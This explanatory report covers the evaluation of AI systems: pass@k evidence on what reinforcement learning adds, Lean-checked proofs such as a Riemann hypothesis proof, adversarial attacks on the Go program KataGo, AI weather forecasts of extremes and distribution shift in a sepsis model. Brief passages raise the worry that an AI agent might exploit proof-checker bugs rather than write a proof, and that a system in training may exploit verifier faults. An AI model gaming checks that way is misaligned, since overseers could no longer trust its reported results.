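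If training had only sharpened the base model, favouring the base model's most likely answers should have worked about as well. A method that does this, similar to lowering the temperature, gave no consistent gain on AIME. Using the base model's first choice at the points of disagreement recovered only a small part of the remaining gain. So the trained model was making some choices that the base model would not usually make. It had also lost variety, since in 256 attempts it solved 61.4% of the problems, while the hybrid solved 67.5%.

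The best evidence for new ability comes from training that supplies a first success. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) gave five models of 7 to 8 billion parameters 256 attempts at every training problem to find the limit of each model's ability. They then trained each model on a small number of a teacher's worked solutions to problems near that limit, followed by ordinary reinforcement learning. After three rounds, pass@256, the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts, was on average 9.8 percentage points higher than for the base models. Reinforcement learning without the worked solutions lowered it by 0.5 points.

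A model can therefore learn to solve problems that it previously failed 256 times. But the worked solutions came from outside, so the experiment is weak evidence that reinforcement learning can discover them alone. Liu and colleagues reported in 2025 that much longer training also increased the number of solvable problems. One of Yang's 20 models, ProRL v2, had unusually long training, and its whole gain on physics came from finishing within the token limit. This is evidence against the idea that longer training is enough, though physics was not the main subject of its training.

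Part of the disagreement is about what pass@k measures. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a program guessing at random would have about a 64% chance of getting the right answer at least once in 1,024 attempts. A base model whose answers vary more will also make more lucky guesses. Large-k scores on such tests are convincing only if someone also checks the reasoning.

These results are a poor guide to the strongest systems, because the models had at most 32 billion parameters and most had trained on a narrow range of problems. A stronger base model can solve more problems at least once in eight attempts, and solving those may bring harder ones within reach. A model of any size still gets no training signal from a problem when all eight attempts fail. Outsiders can't measure how far the largest models have moved beyond their base versions, because companies such as Anthropic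 and OpenAI don't release those versions.

### How a computer checks a proof

Mathematical proofs can be checked unusually strictly. Lean is a programming language for writing proofs, and a small program called its kernel checks every step. If a step is wrong, the check fails, even if the step would convince a reader.

In November 2026, automatic checking made it possible to confirm Levent Alpöge's 17-million-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis within about a day. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes four checks. Experts had already confirmed that the statement in Mathlib, Lean's shared library, expressed the hypothesis correctly. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors. Two independent tools confirmed that the code proved exactly that statement. Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted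 the proof.

Each check rules out a different failure. A valid proof can still prove the wrong statement, for example because a definition contains a mistake. Lean also lets an author declare an axiom, a statement that the kernel accepts without proof, so a dishonest author could declare the Riemann Hypothesis itself as an axiom. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, found that the proof used only Lean's three standard axioms. One of the independent checkers took less than 28 minutes to check the whole proof, while Alpöge's timeline, summarised by Mowshowitz (2026) in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, covers about six weeks of work on finding it.

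Proof checkers are programs and can have bugs. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes a short spike in 2026 in the number of bugs found in Lean's kernel and other proof checkers, as AI models became good at finding them. Some people worried that an AI agent might exploit a bug instead of writing the proof, though Breitner had not seen one do so unless asked. Breitner responded with a checker that is formally proven to be unable to accept a false proof. It was one of two such checkers that accepted the Riemann proof.

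A paper can be described as "checked in Lean" even when its main theorem has not been checked. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 AI-written mathematics papers, and about 45% came with Lean code, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Three papers without Lean code have since been retracted because of a sign error. TheHigherGeometer (2026) quotes Xena's estimate that in about 38 of 290 cases, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper gives a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is a lesser result from the same paper. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered every main theorem, and its description, quoted in the *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), warns that some of the results without Lean proofs "could have issues".

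Human experts can do the checking instead. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a belief about the unit distance problem, which asks how many pairs in a set of points can be exactly one unit apart. Outside mathematicians checked the proof and wrote a companion paper explaining it. But experts could not check thousands of failed attempts during a search.

### OpenAI's results in optimisation

Linear programming means finding the best value of a quantity, such as profit, under a set of limits, such as the hours and materials available. The limits define a polytope, a many-sided shape that may have thousands of dimensions, and the best value, if there is one, can be found at a corner. The simplex method, a standard way to solve these problems, moves from corner to corner along the edges. The polynomial Hirsch conjecture held that any two corners are connected by a fairly short route, whose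 number of edges never exceeds some polynomial in the number of dimensions and sides.

On 24 November 2026, OpenAI released a disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture and a strongly polynomial algorithm for linear programming, one whose number of arithmetic steps doesn't grow with the number of digits in the data. Kalai had led open online collaborations of mathematicians on the Hirsch problem in 2010 and on the sunflower conjecture, a problem about families of sets, in 2015 and 2016. Neither collaboration solved its problem, and OpenAI's papers resolved both on the same day (Kalai, 2026, *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*).

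The optimisation researcher Sophie Huiberts accepted the disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture without reading it, because it came with a Lean certificate. The certificate showed that the disproof was correct, but people still had to judge whether the result was useful. In *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, Huiberts expects it to have little practical effect. An AI model estimated that the smallest polytope in the proof has 10 to the power of 10¹⁹ dimensions, and real simplex programs use tricks that the conjecture does not cover.

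A list of solved problems doesn't show a model's success rate, because the company could have chosen problems that happened to suit the model. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, argues in a post quoted by Mowshowitz that this objection doesn't apply to the Riemann hypothesis, because people had named it in advance as a test of advanced AI. That makes it better evidence than a problem chosen afterwards, though one success still doesn't show how often the method works.

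### Who contributed what?

Alpöge deserves part of the credit for the Riemann proof. He had combined two ideas in a simpler setting, and he steered the work on the full problem towards a similar situation. After that, he writes, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line." For instance, Claude suggested how long a chain of certain mathematical operations needed to be, a step that Alpöge expected to astonish other mathematicians. His timeline begins with a result that OpenAI announced on 6 October, so earlier AI-generated work also contributed.

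Lean's check made the result trustworthy, so Alpöge could release 17 million lines that no person had read, and other mathematicians could believe them the next day. The check could not explain the proof's new ideas, and the Lean and Mathlib communities look forward to work that will. How much search contributed is harder to judge without knowing how many approaches Claude tried and abandoned.

Even less is known about how the Hirsch result was produced. OpenAI has not disclosed the computing time, the model's instructions or the amount of human steering, according to Faisal (2026) in *OpenAI's AI Disproves the Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture in a 57-Page Preprint*. A checker can't settle questions about how a proof was produced. In September OpenAI announced a Lean-certified proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe moving fluids, can predict infinite speeds. Scientific American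 reported an allegation by the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster that the company took on the problem after learning of a method he and Alpöge were using on a related one. OpenAI denied the allegation, which concerns the proof's origin and not its correctness.

A developer could measure how much search with checking and expert advice each contribute by running the same model under different conditions. Suppose the model solves 3% of a set of problems in one attempt, 40% with 1,000 attempts and a verifier, and 60% when an expert also suggests an approach. Search and checking together would account for 37 percentage points, and the expert for another 20. Without such figures, the 2026 proofs can't settle the dispute about sharpening. Even if training only made a model's existing abilities more reliable, the model could still prove a new theorem, because a long search can combine many ordinary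 steps into a new proof.

### Telling strong checking from weak

Yudkowsky expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to work for "anything you can definitely test". Most fields have some way of testing answers, but few tests are as definite as checking a proof in Lean.

| Task | Usual check | What it can miss | Time per check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | Proof checker | A wrongly stated theorem | Minutes to hours |
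| Computer program | Automated tests | Inputs that no test covers | Seconds to hours |
| New drug | Clinical trial | Rare or late side effects | Years |
| Legal argument | Expert opinion or a court's ruling | Flaws the reader does not notice | Hours to years |
| Business strategy | Later profits | The effects of luck and competitors | Years |

One way to test a verifier is to give it wrong answers that look right. If it rejects all 300 of them, its false acceptance rate could still be as high as about 1%, at 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 wrong answers, all rejected. The wrong answers should come from the system the verifier will check, because that system's mistakes may be more convincing than ones a person invents. A second AI model is a weak verifier if it shares the misconceptions of the system it checks. A system in training may also learn to exploit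 any fault in the verifier.

A program can reliably check some parts of legal work, such as whether a cited case exists, a quotation matches the judgment, or a filing meets its deadline. It is much harder to check whether an argument is good. Suppose a model writes a good argument 5% of the time, and a reviewing lawyer approves 80% of good arguments and 20% of bad ones. Only about 17% of the approved arguments are good, and generating a thousand more arguments won't raise that share. A court's ruling is more authoritative, but nobody can submit the same case 64 times, a ruling may take years, and another judge might have ruled differently.

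Business strategies are even harder to check. A company that enters a new market sees what happened, but not what would have happened if it had stayed out. Suppose one way of making such decisions succeeds 60% of the time and the usual way 50%. Detecting the difference reliably would take about 200 comparable decisions with clear outcomes, more than most executives make in a career. A model can write a thousand strategies in an afternoon, but the company can try only one or two, and someone has to use judgement to choose which.

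## Testing what the training data left out

Whether a system learns from automatic checking, examples or self-play, it improves only on the kinds of problem it practises. Coverage is the extent to which training included the situations a system will meet in use. If some of those situations were rare or absent in training, the system can have a serious weakness even though its task has not changed.

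An average can hide such a weakness. Suppose 0.5% of a system's cases are of a kind it never trained on, and it gets them all wrong. If it gets 99% of the others right, its overall accuracy is still 98.5%. People who get 97% of both kinds right score lower overall, though they are far better at the unfamiliar cases.

Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, trained one version of the AI weather model FourCastNet on all the weather from 1979 to 2015, and another on the same data with Category 3 to 5 tropical cyclones deliberately left out. The two versions were about equally accurate on global weather, but the second could not forecast Category 5 storms. It detected that a storm was coming, Sun told UChicago News in *AI is good at weather forecasting. Can it predict freak weather events?*, but "it always predicts it'll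 only be a Category 2 hurricane". Cyclones occupy about 0.5% of the points in a global simulation, according to *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026), so even very large errors at those points barely change a global average.

### How one mistake leads to another

A single mistake can put an imitator in a situation its training data doesn't cover, such as a car drifting towards the verge, and it is then likely to make more mistakes. The total damage depends on the length of the task.

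Let ε be the chance of a mistake at each step on the expert's path, and T the number of steps. In the worst case, the first mistake ruins that step and every later one. The first mistake comes at step t with probability ε(1 − ε)^(t−1) and ruins T − t + 1 steps. The expected loss is the sum of these losses, each multiplied by its probability, and can be on the order of εT². *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives the limit as the smaller of T and εT², since the loss can't exceed the T steps of the run.

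With ε = 0.01 and T = 100, εT² is 100, so the formula allows the imitator to lose all 100 steps. The exact sum gives an expected loss of about 37 steps. If each mistake affected only the step on which it happened, the expected loss would be εT, or 1 step. A tester who checked the policy only on the expert's records would measure 99% accuracy in both cases.

With ε = 0.001, doubling the length of a run from 100 steps to 200 nearly quadruples the expected loss, from about 4.9 steps to 18.8.

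One remedy is DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), which collects the missing examples. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010) analyses this method.

1. Train a policy on the expert's records.
2. Let the policy act, and record the situations it reaches.
3. Ask the expert what they would have done in each of those situations.
4. Add the answers to the training data, retrain the policy and return to step 2.

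The policy therefore learns how to recover from its own mistakes. This reduces the loss to the order of εT if the policy can reach the low error rate ε in the situations it gets itself into, and if its mistakes are recoverable. *How To Guide Your Learner* (2023) measures recoverability with μ, the largest loss that one wrong action can cause if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. The total loss is then of the order of μεT. If each mistake loses at most 5 steps, the total loss in the example is about 5 steps instead of 37.

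A car can recover from drifting towards the verge, but not from driving off a bridge. If mistakes are irreversible, μ may be as large as T, and the limit is again εT². *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* proves that without further assumptions no method can avoid this, even if it can query the expert during training. DAgger also takes a lot of the expert's time, and it lets an unfinished policy act, so developers need a simulator or a person ready to intervene.

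### Learning from a fixed log

Hospitals and banks often have years of records but can't try out a new policy on patients or customers while it is still learning. A system can still learn from the records to make better decisions than the staff did, because the records include outcomes. But the records must contain the actions that the better policy would take, in the situations where it would take them.

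Let b(a|s) be the probability that staff chose action a in situation s, and π(a|s) the probability that the new policy would choose it. The ratio π/b must not be too large in the situations the new policy would encounter. Suppose doctors treated 10,000 patients with the same condition and gave drug B to 100 of them. For a policy that always gives drug B, the ratio is 100, and only those 100 records are direct evidence of how the policy would perform. If no doctor had given drug B, the log would contain no direct evidence about it.

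The shortage is worse when a policy makes several decisions in a row. If the staff's choice matches the new policy's half the time at each of ten steps, only about one logged sequence in 1,024 matches it at every step.

Poor coverage can also make a bad policy look excellent, because luck most affects the averages of rarely tried actions. Suppose 20 drugs each cure half of all patients, and the log has thousands of patients on one drug but only ten on each of the other 19. There is about a two in three chance that at least one of the 19 cured eight or more of its ten patients. A system that picks the drug with the best record would probably choose one of the 19 and predict a cure rate of 80% or more. To detect this, a buyer can ask how many logged cases match what the new policy would do. If there are only a few, the predicted improvement may be due to luck.

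### The Go programs with a blind spot

A self-play program generates millions of situations to learn from, but only ones that arise between copies of itself. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program in 2023, learned in much the same way as AlphaGo Zero. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained programs, called adversaries, solely to beat KataGo. Each adversary played against a fixed copy of KataGo and could use its network to predict replies, but had no access to the network's parameters.

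The first adversary tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. It was trained with 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo, and it won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search. A simple rule against early passing stopped it completely. The researchers then trained a new adversary against the protected program and found a weakness that was much harder to fix.

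The new adversary lets KataGo build a large group of stones in a ring, then captures the whole group. KataGo usually estimates its chance of winning at more than 99% for most of the game, and the estimate often falls only one move before the capture. Searching further ahead helps KataGo but doesn't fully protect it from this attack.

| Positions KataGo searches per move | Games won by the adversary | Games played |
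|---|---|---|
| No search | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

The researchers estimate that KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players when it searches 4,096 positions per move. Searching 10 million positions takes more than an hour per move, even on expensive home equipment. Training the adversary took 2,223 GPU-days, or about $53,000 at an assumed $1 per GPU-hour. That is 14% of the computing used to train KataGo. The adversary plays Go badly and loses to amateurs, so it must be exploiting a specific weakness in KataGo.

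A person can exploit the weakness too. Kellin Pelrine, the Go expert on the team, learned the method by studying the adversary's games and then, without a computer's help, won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server. Pelrine also won after giving the program a nine-stone head start, an advantage that would let a human professional beat almost anyone. Other people have since used the method against several other Go programs.

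KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of its self-play games from ring-shaped positions. The original adversary then won almost no games. After further training with about half as much computing as before, the adversary won 47% of 400 games against the improved program, still by capturing rings.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences more thoroughly in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* One was KataGo's own training on known attacks, which by December 2023 had continued for more than twice as long. A new adversary, trained with 6% as much computing as KataGo, still won 91% of games when KataGo searched 512 positions per move. It used a different trick, which led KataGo to give away two stones for no reason. This trick worked less well against deeper search, but another adversary, which captured rings, won 56% of games against the May 2024 version even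 when KataGo searched 65,536 positions per move.

In another defence, the researchers spent nine rounds training a new adversary to beat KataGo and then training KataGo against it. The final program rarely lost to the adversaries it had trained against. But a new adversary, trained with less than 5% of the computing used to train the program, won 81% of their games when the program searched 512 positions per move.

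The remaining defence replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a vision transformer, a design that relates distant parts of the board more directly. The new program played at a professional level but also lost to ring attacks. The original type of network is therefore probably not the cause of the weakness, and Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play. In self-play, the opponent has the same habits as the program and may never build the positions that would expose a mistake.

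KataGo is superhuman against opponents who play ordinary good Go, but a competent amateur who knows the trick can beat it. KataGo had been public since 2019, yet Wang and colleagues know of nobody who exploited these weaknesses before their research. Years of ordinary use, even by professionals, are therefore weak evidence that a system has no such weaknesses.

A system's worst-case performance matters more when someone is trying to make it fail. KataGo's weakness in ring positions matters little to a player who uses it to review their own games, because those positions are rare. A bank's fraud detector faces people who make money by finding fraud it misses, so its average accuracy on past fraud is a poor guide to the bank's future losses.

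The defences increased the computation needed for an attack, and Wang and colleagues think that much more training of this kind might eventually make attacks impractical. But a novice can learn to avoid the ring trap from a short explanation, while KataGo did not learn the general idea even from a large number of examples.

### Record-breaking weather

AI weather models learn from past weather, so record-breaking weather takes them beyond their training examples. Physical models instead calculate the weather from equations for the atmosphere, which still apply at temperatures nobody has measured before. *Turning Up the Heat* (2025) found that two AI models, GraphCast and Pangu-Weather, gave forecasts that were too cold during several American heat waves, including the record-breaking one of June 2021.

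In April 2026, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues published a larger test, *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*. They divided the world's land into small squares and listed every time in 2020 that a square broke its 1979–2017 record for that month. They found 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. They then compared three AI models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Fuxi, with HRES, the leading physical model, run by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts.

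Over the whole year, the AI models were more accurate than HRES on wind, and all except Pangu-Weather were more accurate on temperature at most forecast lengths. On record-breaking weather, HRES was more accurate than all of them at almost every forecast length. The AI models predicted too few records and underestimated how extreme they would be. Their errors grew almost in proportion to how far the weather broke the record, as if their forecasts had a soft upper limit. *Traditional models still 'outperform AI' for extreme weather forecasts* (Tandon, 2026) quotes Erich Fischer, one of the researchers, calling the result a "warning shot" against replacing physical models too quickly.

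Statisticians replied that scoring forecasts only on record days is unfair to a cautious forecaster. Suppose tomorrow's temperature is equally likely to be 34, 37 or 40°C, and 40 would be a record. The average squared error is 6 for a forecast of 37 and 15 for a forecast of 40. But on days when the temperature does reach 40, the first forecast is 3 degrees too low and the second is exactly right. AI models that give a single forecast are often trained on squared error, which pushes their forecasts toward the average of what might happen. HRES instead calculates one possible course of the weather, which is sometimes extreme.

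Zhang and colleagues knew of this problem and added tests that count false alarms, and HRES still did better. In *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events*, Biegert, Allen and colleagues (2026) used a statistical method to convert every forecast into a range of probabilities. They then scored all days, giving weight only to temperatures, winds, pressures or rainfall beyond an extreme threshold. Scored this way, GraphCast and FuXi gave the most useful forecasts in most settings, even for record-breaking events.

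The two results are compatible because GraphCast's forecast can contain more information about a coming record than HRES's and still predict too low a value. A weather service that corrects the value can benefit from that information, but someone who reads the raw forecast will be underprepared. Biegert and colleagues also fitted their conversion to the same days they scored it on and used a much coarser map, so they measured the models' potential value rather than the value of the forecasts users received.

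Newer AI models produce an ensemble, a set of perhaps 50 possible forecasts, which shows how likely an extreme is. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compares two of these models with the European Centre's physical ensemble, with and without a standard statistical correction, on heat over land in 2022. It reports the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the forecast probability and what happened.

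| | Heat records hotter than every forecast in the ensemble | Improvement in Brier score for records, three days ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Physical ensemble | 39–45% | – |
| Physical ensemble, corrected | 9–16% | 14% |
| WeatherGen (AI) | 11–21% | 21% |
| WeatherNext 2 (AI) | 9–17% | 24% |

The corrected physical ensemble missed as few records as the AI models, but partly because it forecast too many. The AI models' probabilities were close to the actual frequency of records.

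These figures depend on which account of past weather is treated as the truth. Wessel and colleagues used the European Centre's operational analysis, its best estimate of current conditions. That analysis contains 795,818 heat records for 2022, and an older reconstruction called ERA5 contains 622,799, but only 317,268 appear in both. Measured against ERA5, the AI models lost most of their lead and sometimes did worse than the physical ensemble. Measured against readings from 5,778 weather stations, they led again, with Brier scores 7–19% better than the physical ensemble's. But about half of the stations' records were hotter than any forecast in the AI ensembles.

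This is good evidence that recent AI ensembles beat the physical one on record heat, at least in 2022. Wessel and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't show they can forecast unprecedented events in general. In June 2026, Zhang and his colleague Sebastian Engelke said they were testing such ensembles and suspected similar limits (Dumé, 2026, *Physics-based models still beat AI for predicting extreme weather events*).

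Cyclone forecasts partly support both sides. Chalumeau and colleagues found that for about 90% of 41 storms in 2025, FGN, the model behind WeatherNext 2, predicted the location better than the physical ensemble did. But it underestimated the strongest winds, which the physical ensemble predicted more accurately. The training data may be partly to blame. ERA5 understates cyclone winds, so a model can be trained on thousands of storms without an accurate example of a very strong one.

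The builders of WeatherNext Cyclones added a database of past cyclones to its training data. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* reports that, for storms from 2023 to 2025, the model's forecasts of track, strength and size were as accurate as those that leading operational models made a day or more later. It can also produce 1,000 forecasts at a time, which makes it more likely that at least one includes a rare event. Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext 3* announces a newer model with finer detail, but gives no figures for record-breaking weather.

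Weather that breaks records in one region may resemble past weather in another. In 2024 Dubai had about twice as much rain as the largest amount in the region's training data, yet GraphCast and another AI model forecast it up to eight days ahead. According to the review *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (2026), Sun and colleagues attribute this to similar weather elsewhere in the training data. In the published 2025 version of their cyclone experiment, they also found signs that a model can learn from strong storms in one ocean to forecast them in another. It is therefore useful to check whether the training data contain the same kind of event anywhere, not just in the region being forecast.

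A few examples may be enough to fill such a gap. Sun's team found that including as few as five simulated extreme events in training can substantially improve forecasts of rare ones, according to Smart Cities Dive (2026). KataGo's developers had less success with added examples, but their program's opponents could look for new gaps.

### How to look for gaps

A tester can start by asking people who do the work to help list the kinds of cases the system will handle, then count how many of each the training data contain. For example, a company might want a system to assess damage to houses. If its specialists have always handled mine collapses on paper, its computer records will contain almost no such cases.

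| Cause of damage | Claims in training | Claims per year | Expected in a random test of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burst pipe | 60,000 | 12,000 | 600 |
| Storm | 35,000 | 7,000 | 350 |
| Fire | 4,500 | 900 | 45 |
| Mine collapse | 12 | 100 | 5 |

Suppose the system gets 30% of mine collapses wrong. A random test of 1,000 claims will include about five mine collapses, and the system has a 17% chance of getting all five right. If the tester instead selects 60 past mine collapses from the paper files, the system will get about 18 wrong, making the problem obvious. The tester also needs to count combinations, because the training data may include many fires and many thatched roofs but no thatched roof on fire.

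A system that passes every test can still fail in use. If it fails with probability p on each case, the chance of no failures in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives p ≈ 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 1,000 cases without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as 0.3%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, a system that handles a million cases a year would fail 3,000 times a year.

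Random tests usually miss rare faults. If a fault affects 1 case in 10,000, the probability that 1,000 random cases will all miss it is 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 90%. Finding it with 95% probability takes about 30,000 random cases. If the tester can guess where the fault lies and choose cases in which it is 100 times more common, about 300 cases give the same probability.

The rule of three assumes that the test cases are independent and resemble the cases the system will face in use. A thousand cases made by rewording 100 originals may provide little more information than the originals alone, which would raise the upper limit on the failure rate from 0.3% to about 3%. The rule also doesn't hold when an opponent chooses the cases. KataGo could have won thousands of games in a row against ordinary players and still have lost the next one to Pelrine.

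So the tester should also try to make the system fail. Experienced staff can supply the strangest cases they remember, and a program can search for inputs that cause mistakes, as the Go adversaries did. A developer can also copy Sun's experiment by removing one kind of case from the training data, retraining the system and testing it on that kind. The result suggests how the system will behave in situations that nobody thought to list. Warning signs include predictions that never go beyond a certain level and errors that grow as cases become more unusual.

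A system can abstain on unfamiliar cases and pass them to a person. Suppose 5% of cases are unfamiliar, and the system gets 20% of those and 1% of the rest wrong. Its overall error rate is 1.95%. If it passes all the unfamiliar cases to staff who get 5% of them wrong, the combined error rate falls to 1.2%.

This works only if the system can detect which cases are unfamiliar, and its own confidence may be an unreliable signal. KataGo estimated that it was almost certain to win in positions it was about to lose. A separate check, such as counting similar cases in the training data, is safer. The tester should then measure how many of the known difficult cases the system hands over.

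Suppose a system abstains on the hardest fifth of cases and is right in 99% of the rest. A company can't fairly claim on that basis that the system outperforms staff who are right in 97% of all cases, because the staff may also be right in 99% of the easier ones. The company could make a fair comparison by testing the staff on the cases the system accepted, or by comparing staff working alone with staff and system working together on all cases.

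## Testing what happens when conditions change after training

A hospital can test a diagnostic system on plenty of cases of every kind, and the system can still do badly a year later or in another city, because a test score measures performance only under the conditions of the test. Patients, equipment and diseases change. These distribution shifts can affect the mix of cases or how inputs relate to outcomes.

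### Three kinds of shift

Let x be the information a system receives about a case and y the right answer. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) defines three kinds of shift by what changes and what stays the same.

In covariate shift, the mix of inputs, p(x), changes, but the right answer for a given input, p(y|x), does not. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and used at night. The correct label for a pedestrian is the same at night, but the model was trained on few dark images.

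In label shift, also called prior probability shift, the frequency of each answer, p(y), changes, but the cases with each answer look the same as before. This can happen when a test designed for hospital patients is used to screen the general public, where the illness is rarer even if it looks no different in the people who have it.

In concept shift, the inputs look the same but p(y|x) changes. A fever and a cough that suggested flu in early 2019 often meant COVID-19 a year later.

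Each kind needs a different remedy. A developer can add night-time images to deal with the first example, and a hospital can often deal with the second by changing the score that triggers an alarm. Concept shift requires new cases with new answers, and it is easy to miss because the inputs look normal.

Real changes often combine several kinds of shift. *Considerations for Quality Control Monitoring of Machine Learning Models in Clinical Practice* uses the pandemic's effect on forecasts of hospital patient numbers as an example of concept shift, but the patients also became sicker on average, which changed the inputs. *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026) notes criticism that it is too simple to assume only covariate shift or only label shift for common tasks.

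### When an illness becomes rarer

Suppose a system raises an alarm for 90% of ill patients (its sensitivity) and correctly clears 95% of healthy ones (its specificity).

| Share of patients who are ill | Correct alarms per 1,000 patients | False alarms per 1,000 patients | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90 | 45 | 67% |
| 1% | 9 | 49.5 | 15% |

The system recognises illness equally well in both rows. But doctors who learned to act on its alarms in the first setting would be wrong most of the time if they did the same in the second.

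If only the frequency of illness has changed, the hospital can estimate the new frequency from the alarm rate before it has any diagnoses. The system raises alarms for 90% of ill patients and 5% of healthy ones, so if a share r of patients is ill, the alarm rate is a = 0.9r + 0.05(1 − r). Solving for r gives r = (a − 0.05)/0.85. An alarm rate of 5.85%, for example, gives an estimate of 1%.

The estimate fails if something else has changed too. Suppose a new scanner raises the false alarm rate from 5% to 8%. With 1% of patients ill, the alarm rate would be about 8.8%, and the formula would put the share of ill patients at 4.5%.

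### A limit on the error in use

There is a standard limit on how much harm a shift can do to a yes-or-no classifier, proved by Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. Let ε_S(h) be the error rate of a rule h in the training setting S, and ε_T(h) its error rate in the setting T where people use it. Leaving out a term for the limited size of the samples,

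ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½d(S, T) + λ

A system's error in use is at most its error in training, plus a distance between the two settings (½d), plus the combined error of the single rule that does best across both (λ). Any two rules the system could have learned may disagree more often in one setting than in the other, and ½d is the largest such difference for any pair.

The proof compares the system with that best single rule. In use, the system can be wrong only where the best rule is wrong or where the two disagree. They disagree at most ½d more often in use than in training. In training, they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong. Adding these bounds gives the formula. If λ is large, no rule works well in both settings, and training in one prepares the system poorly for the other.

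Developers can approximate the distance without any answers from the new setting, by training a second program to tell which setting a case came from. If that program's error rate is e, ½d is roughly 1 − 2e. Suppose a classifier has a 5% error rate in training, λ is 2%, and the second program is wrong 20% of the time, which makes ½d about 60%. The limit on the classifier's error rate in the new setting is then 5% + 60% + 2% = 67%, which is worse than tossing a coin. Its actual error rate there might still be 5%, because the second program may be relying on a harmless difference, such as the hospital's name in the corner of each image.

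The limit is loose because it allows for the worst pair of rules the system could have learned. Nobody can measure λ without answers from the new setting, and the missing term for sample size can be enormous for a large neural network. Breitholtz and Johansson (2023), in *Practicality of generalization guarantees for unsupervised domain adaptation with neural networks*, calculated four similar limits for classifiers of handwritten digits and chest X-rays. At first, all four allowed error rates above 100%. Some became informative when they measured how far training moved each network from a version already trained briefly on part of the data. They also had to assume that the right answer for a given image was the same in both settings, which they say nobody can verify statistically.

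When the new setting contains cases unlike any in training, the change in p(y|x) is undefined, because there is no record of what the answer would have been in the old setting. Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, handle this by pairing each new case mainly with similar old ones and comparing the answers. Their method needs labelled cases from the new setting, so it is more useful for diagnosing a shift than for guaranteeing in advance that a system will still perform well after one.

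### Shortcuts and ties

Shortcut learning happens when a model relies on a cue that predicts the answer only in the training setting. For example, a hospital might use a portable X-ray machine for 90% of its pneumonia patients, who are too ill to leave their beds, and for 10% of everyone else. A model that looks only at which machine took the picture is right 90% of the time. If relying on the visible signs in the lungs would make it right only 85% of the time, training favours relying on the machine. At a second hospital, which uses portable machines for everyone, the model diagnoses pneumonia in every patient, so if 10% of them have it, the model is right 10% of the time.

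If the lungs and the machine are equally good cues, training doesn't favor either, so which one a model relies on may depend on the random numbers it started with. Researchers call this underspecification, meaning that many models score equally well on the test but behave differently in use. A real model would probably combine the cues, in proportions that vary from one training run to the next.

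Cases from other hospitals can reveal both problems, but a larger test set from the first hospital would not, since the machine is a good cue there. A developer can also train the same system ten times from different random starts. If all ten score about 90% at the first hospital but between 60% and 90% at another, the first hospital's test did not determine how well the chosen model would perform elsewhere.

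### A sepsis alarm in other hospitals

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that doctors need to treat quickly. In 2018 Epic Systems, which makes software for hospital records, released a model to predict sepsis, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. The usual measure of such models is the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen one who doesn't. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

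In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021), Karandeep Singh and colleagues tested Epic's sepsis prediction model on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital. Its AUC was 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. The model missed 67% of the patients with sepsis, even though it raised alarms for 18% of all patients.

Singh explained in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when clinicians acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model also used antibiotics as an input, so it could score well by detecting that a doctor already suspected sepsis, which is useless as a warning. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) cites a later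 study in which the AUC fell from 0.62 to 0.47 when the test counted only predictions made before treatment. One would expect this drop if the model relied on that shortcut, though the different definitions of sepsis also explain part of the gap between Epic's figures and Michigan's.

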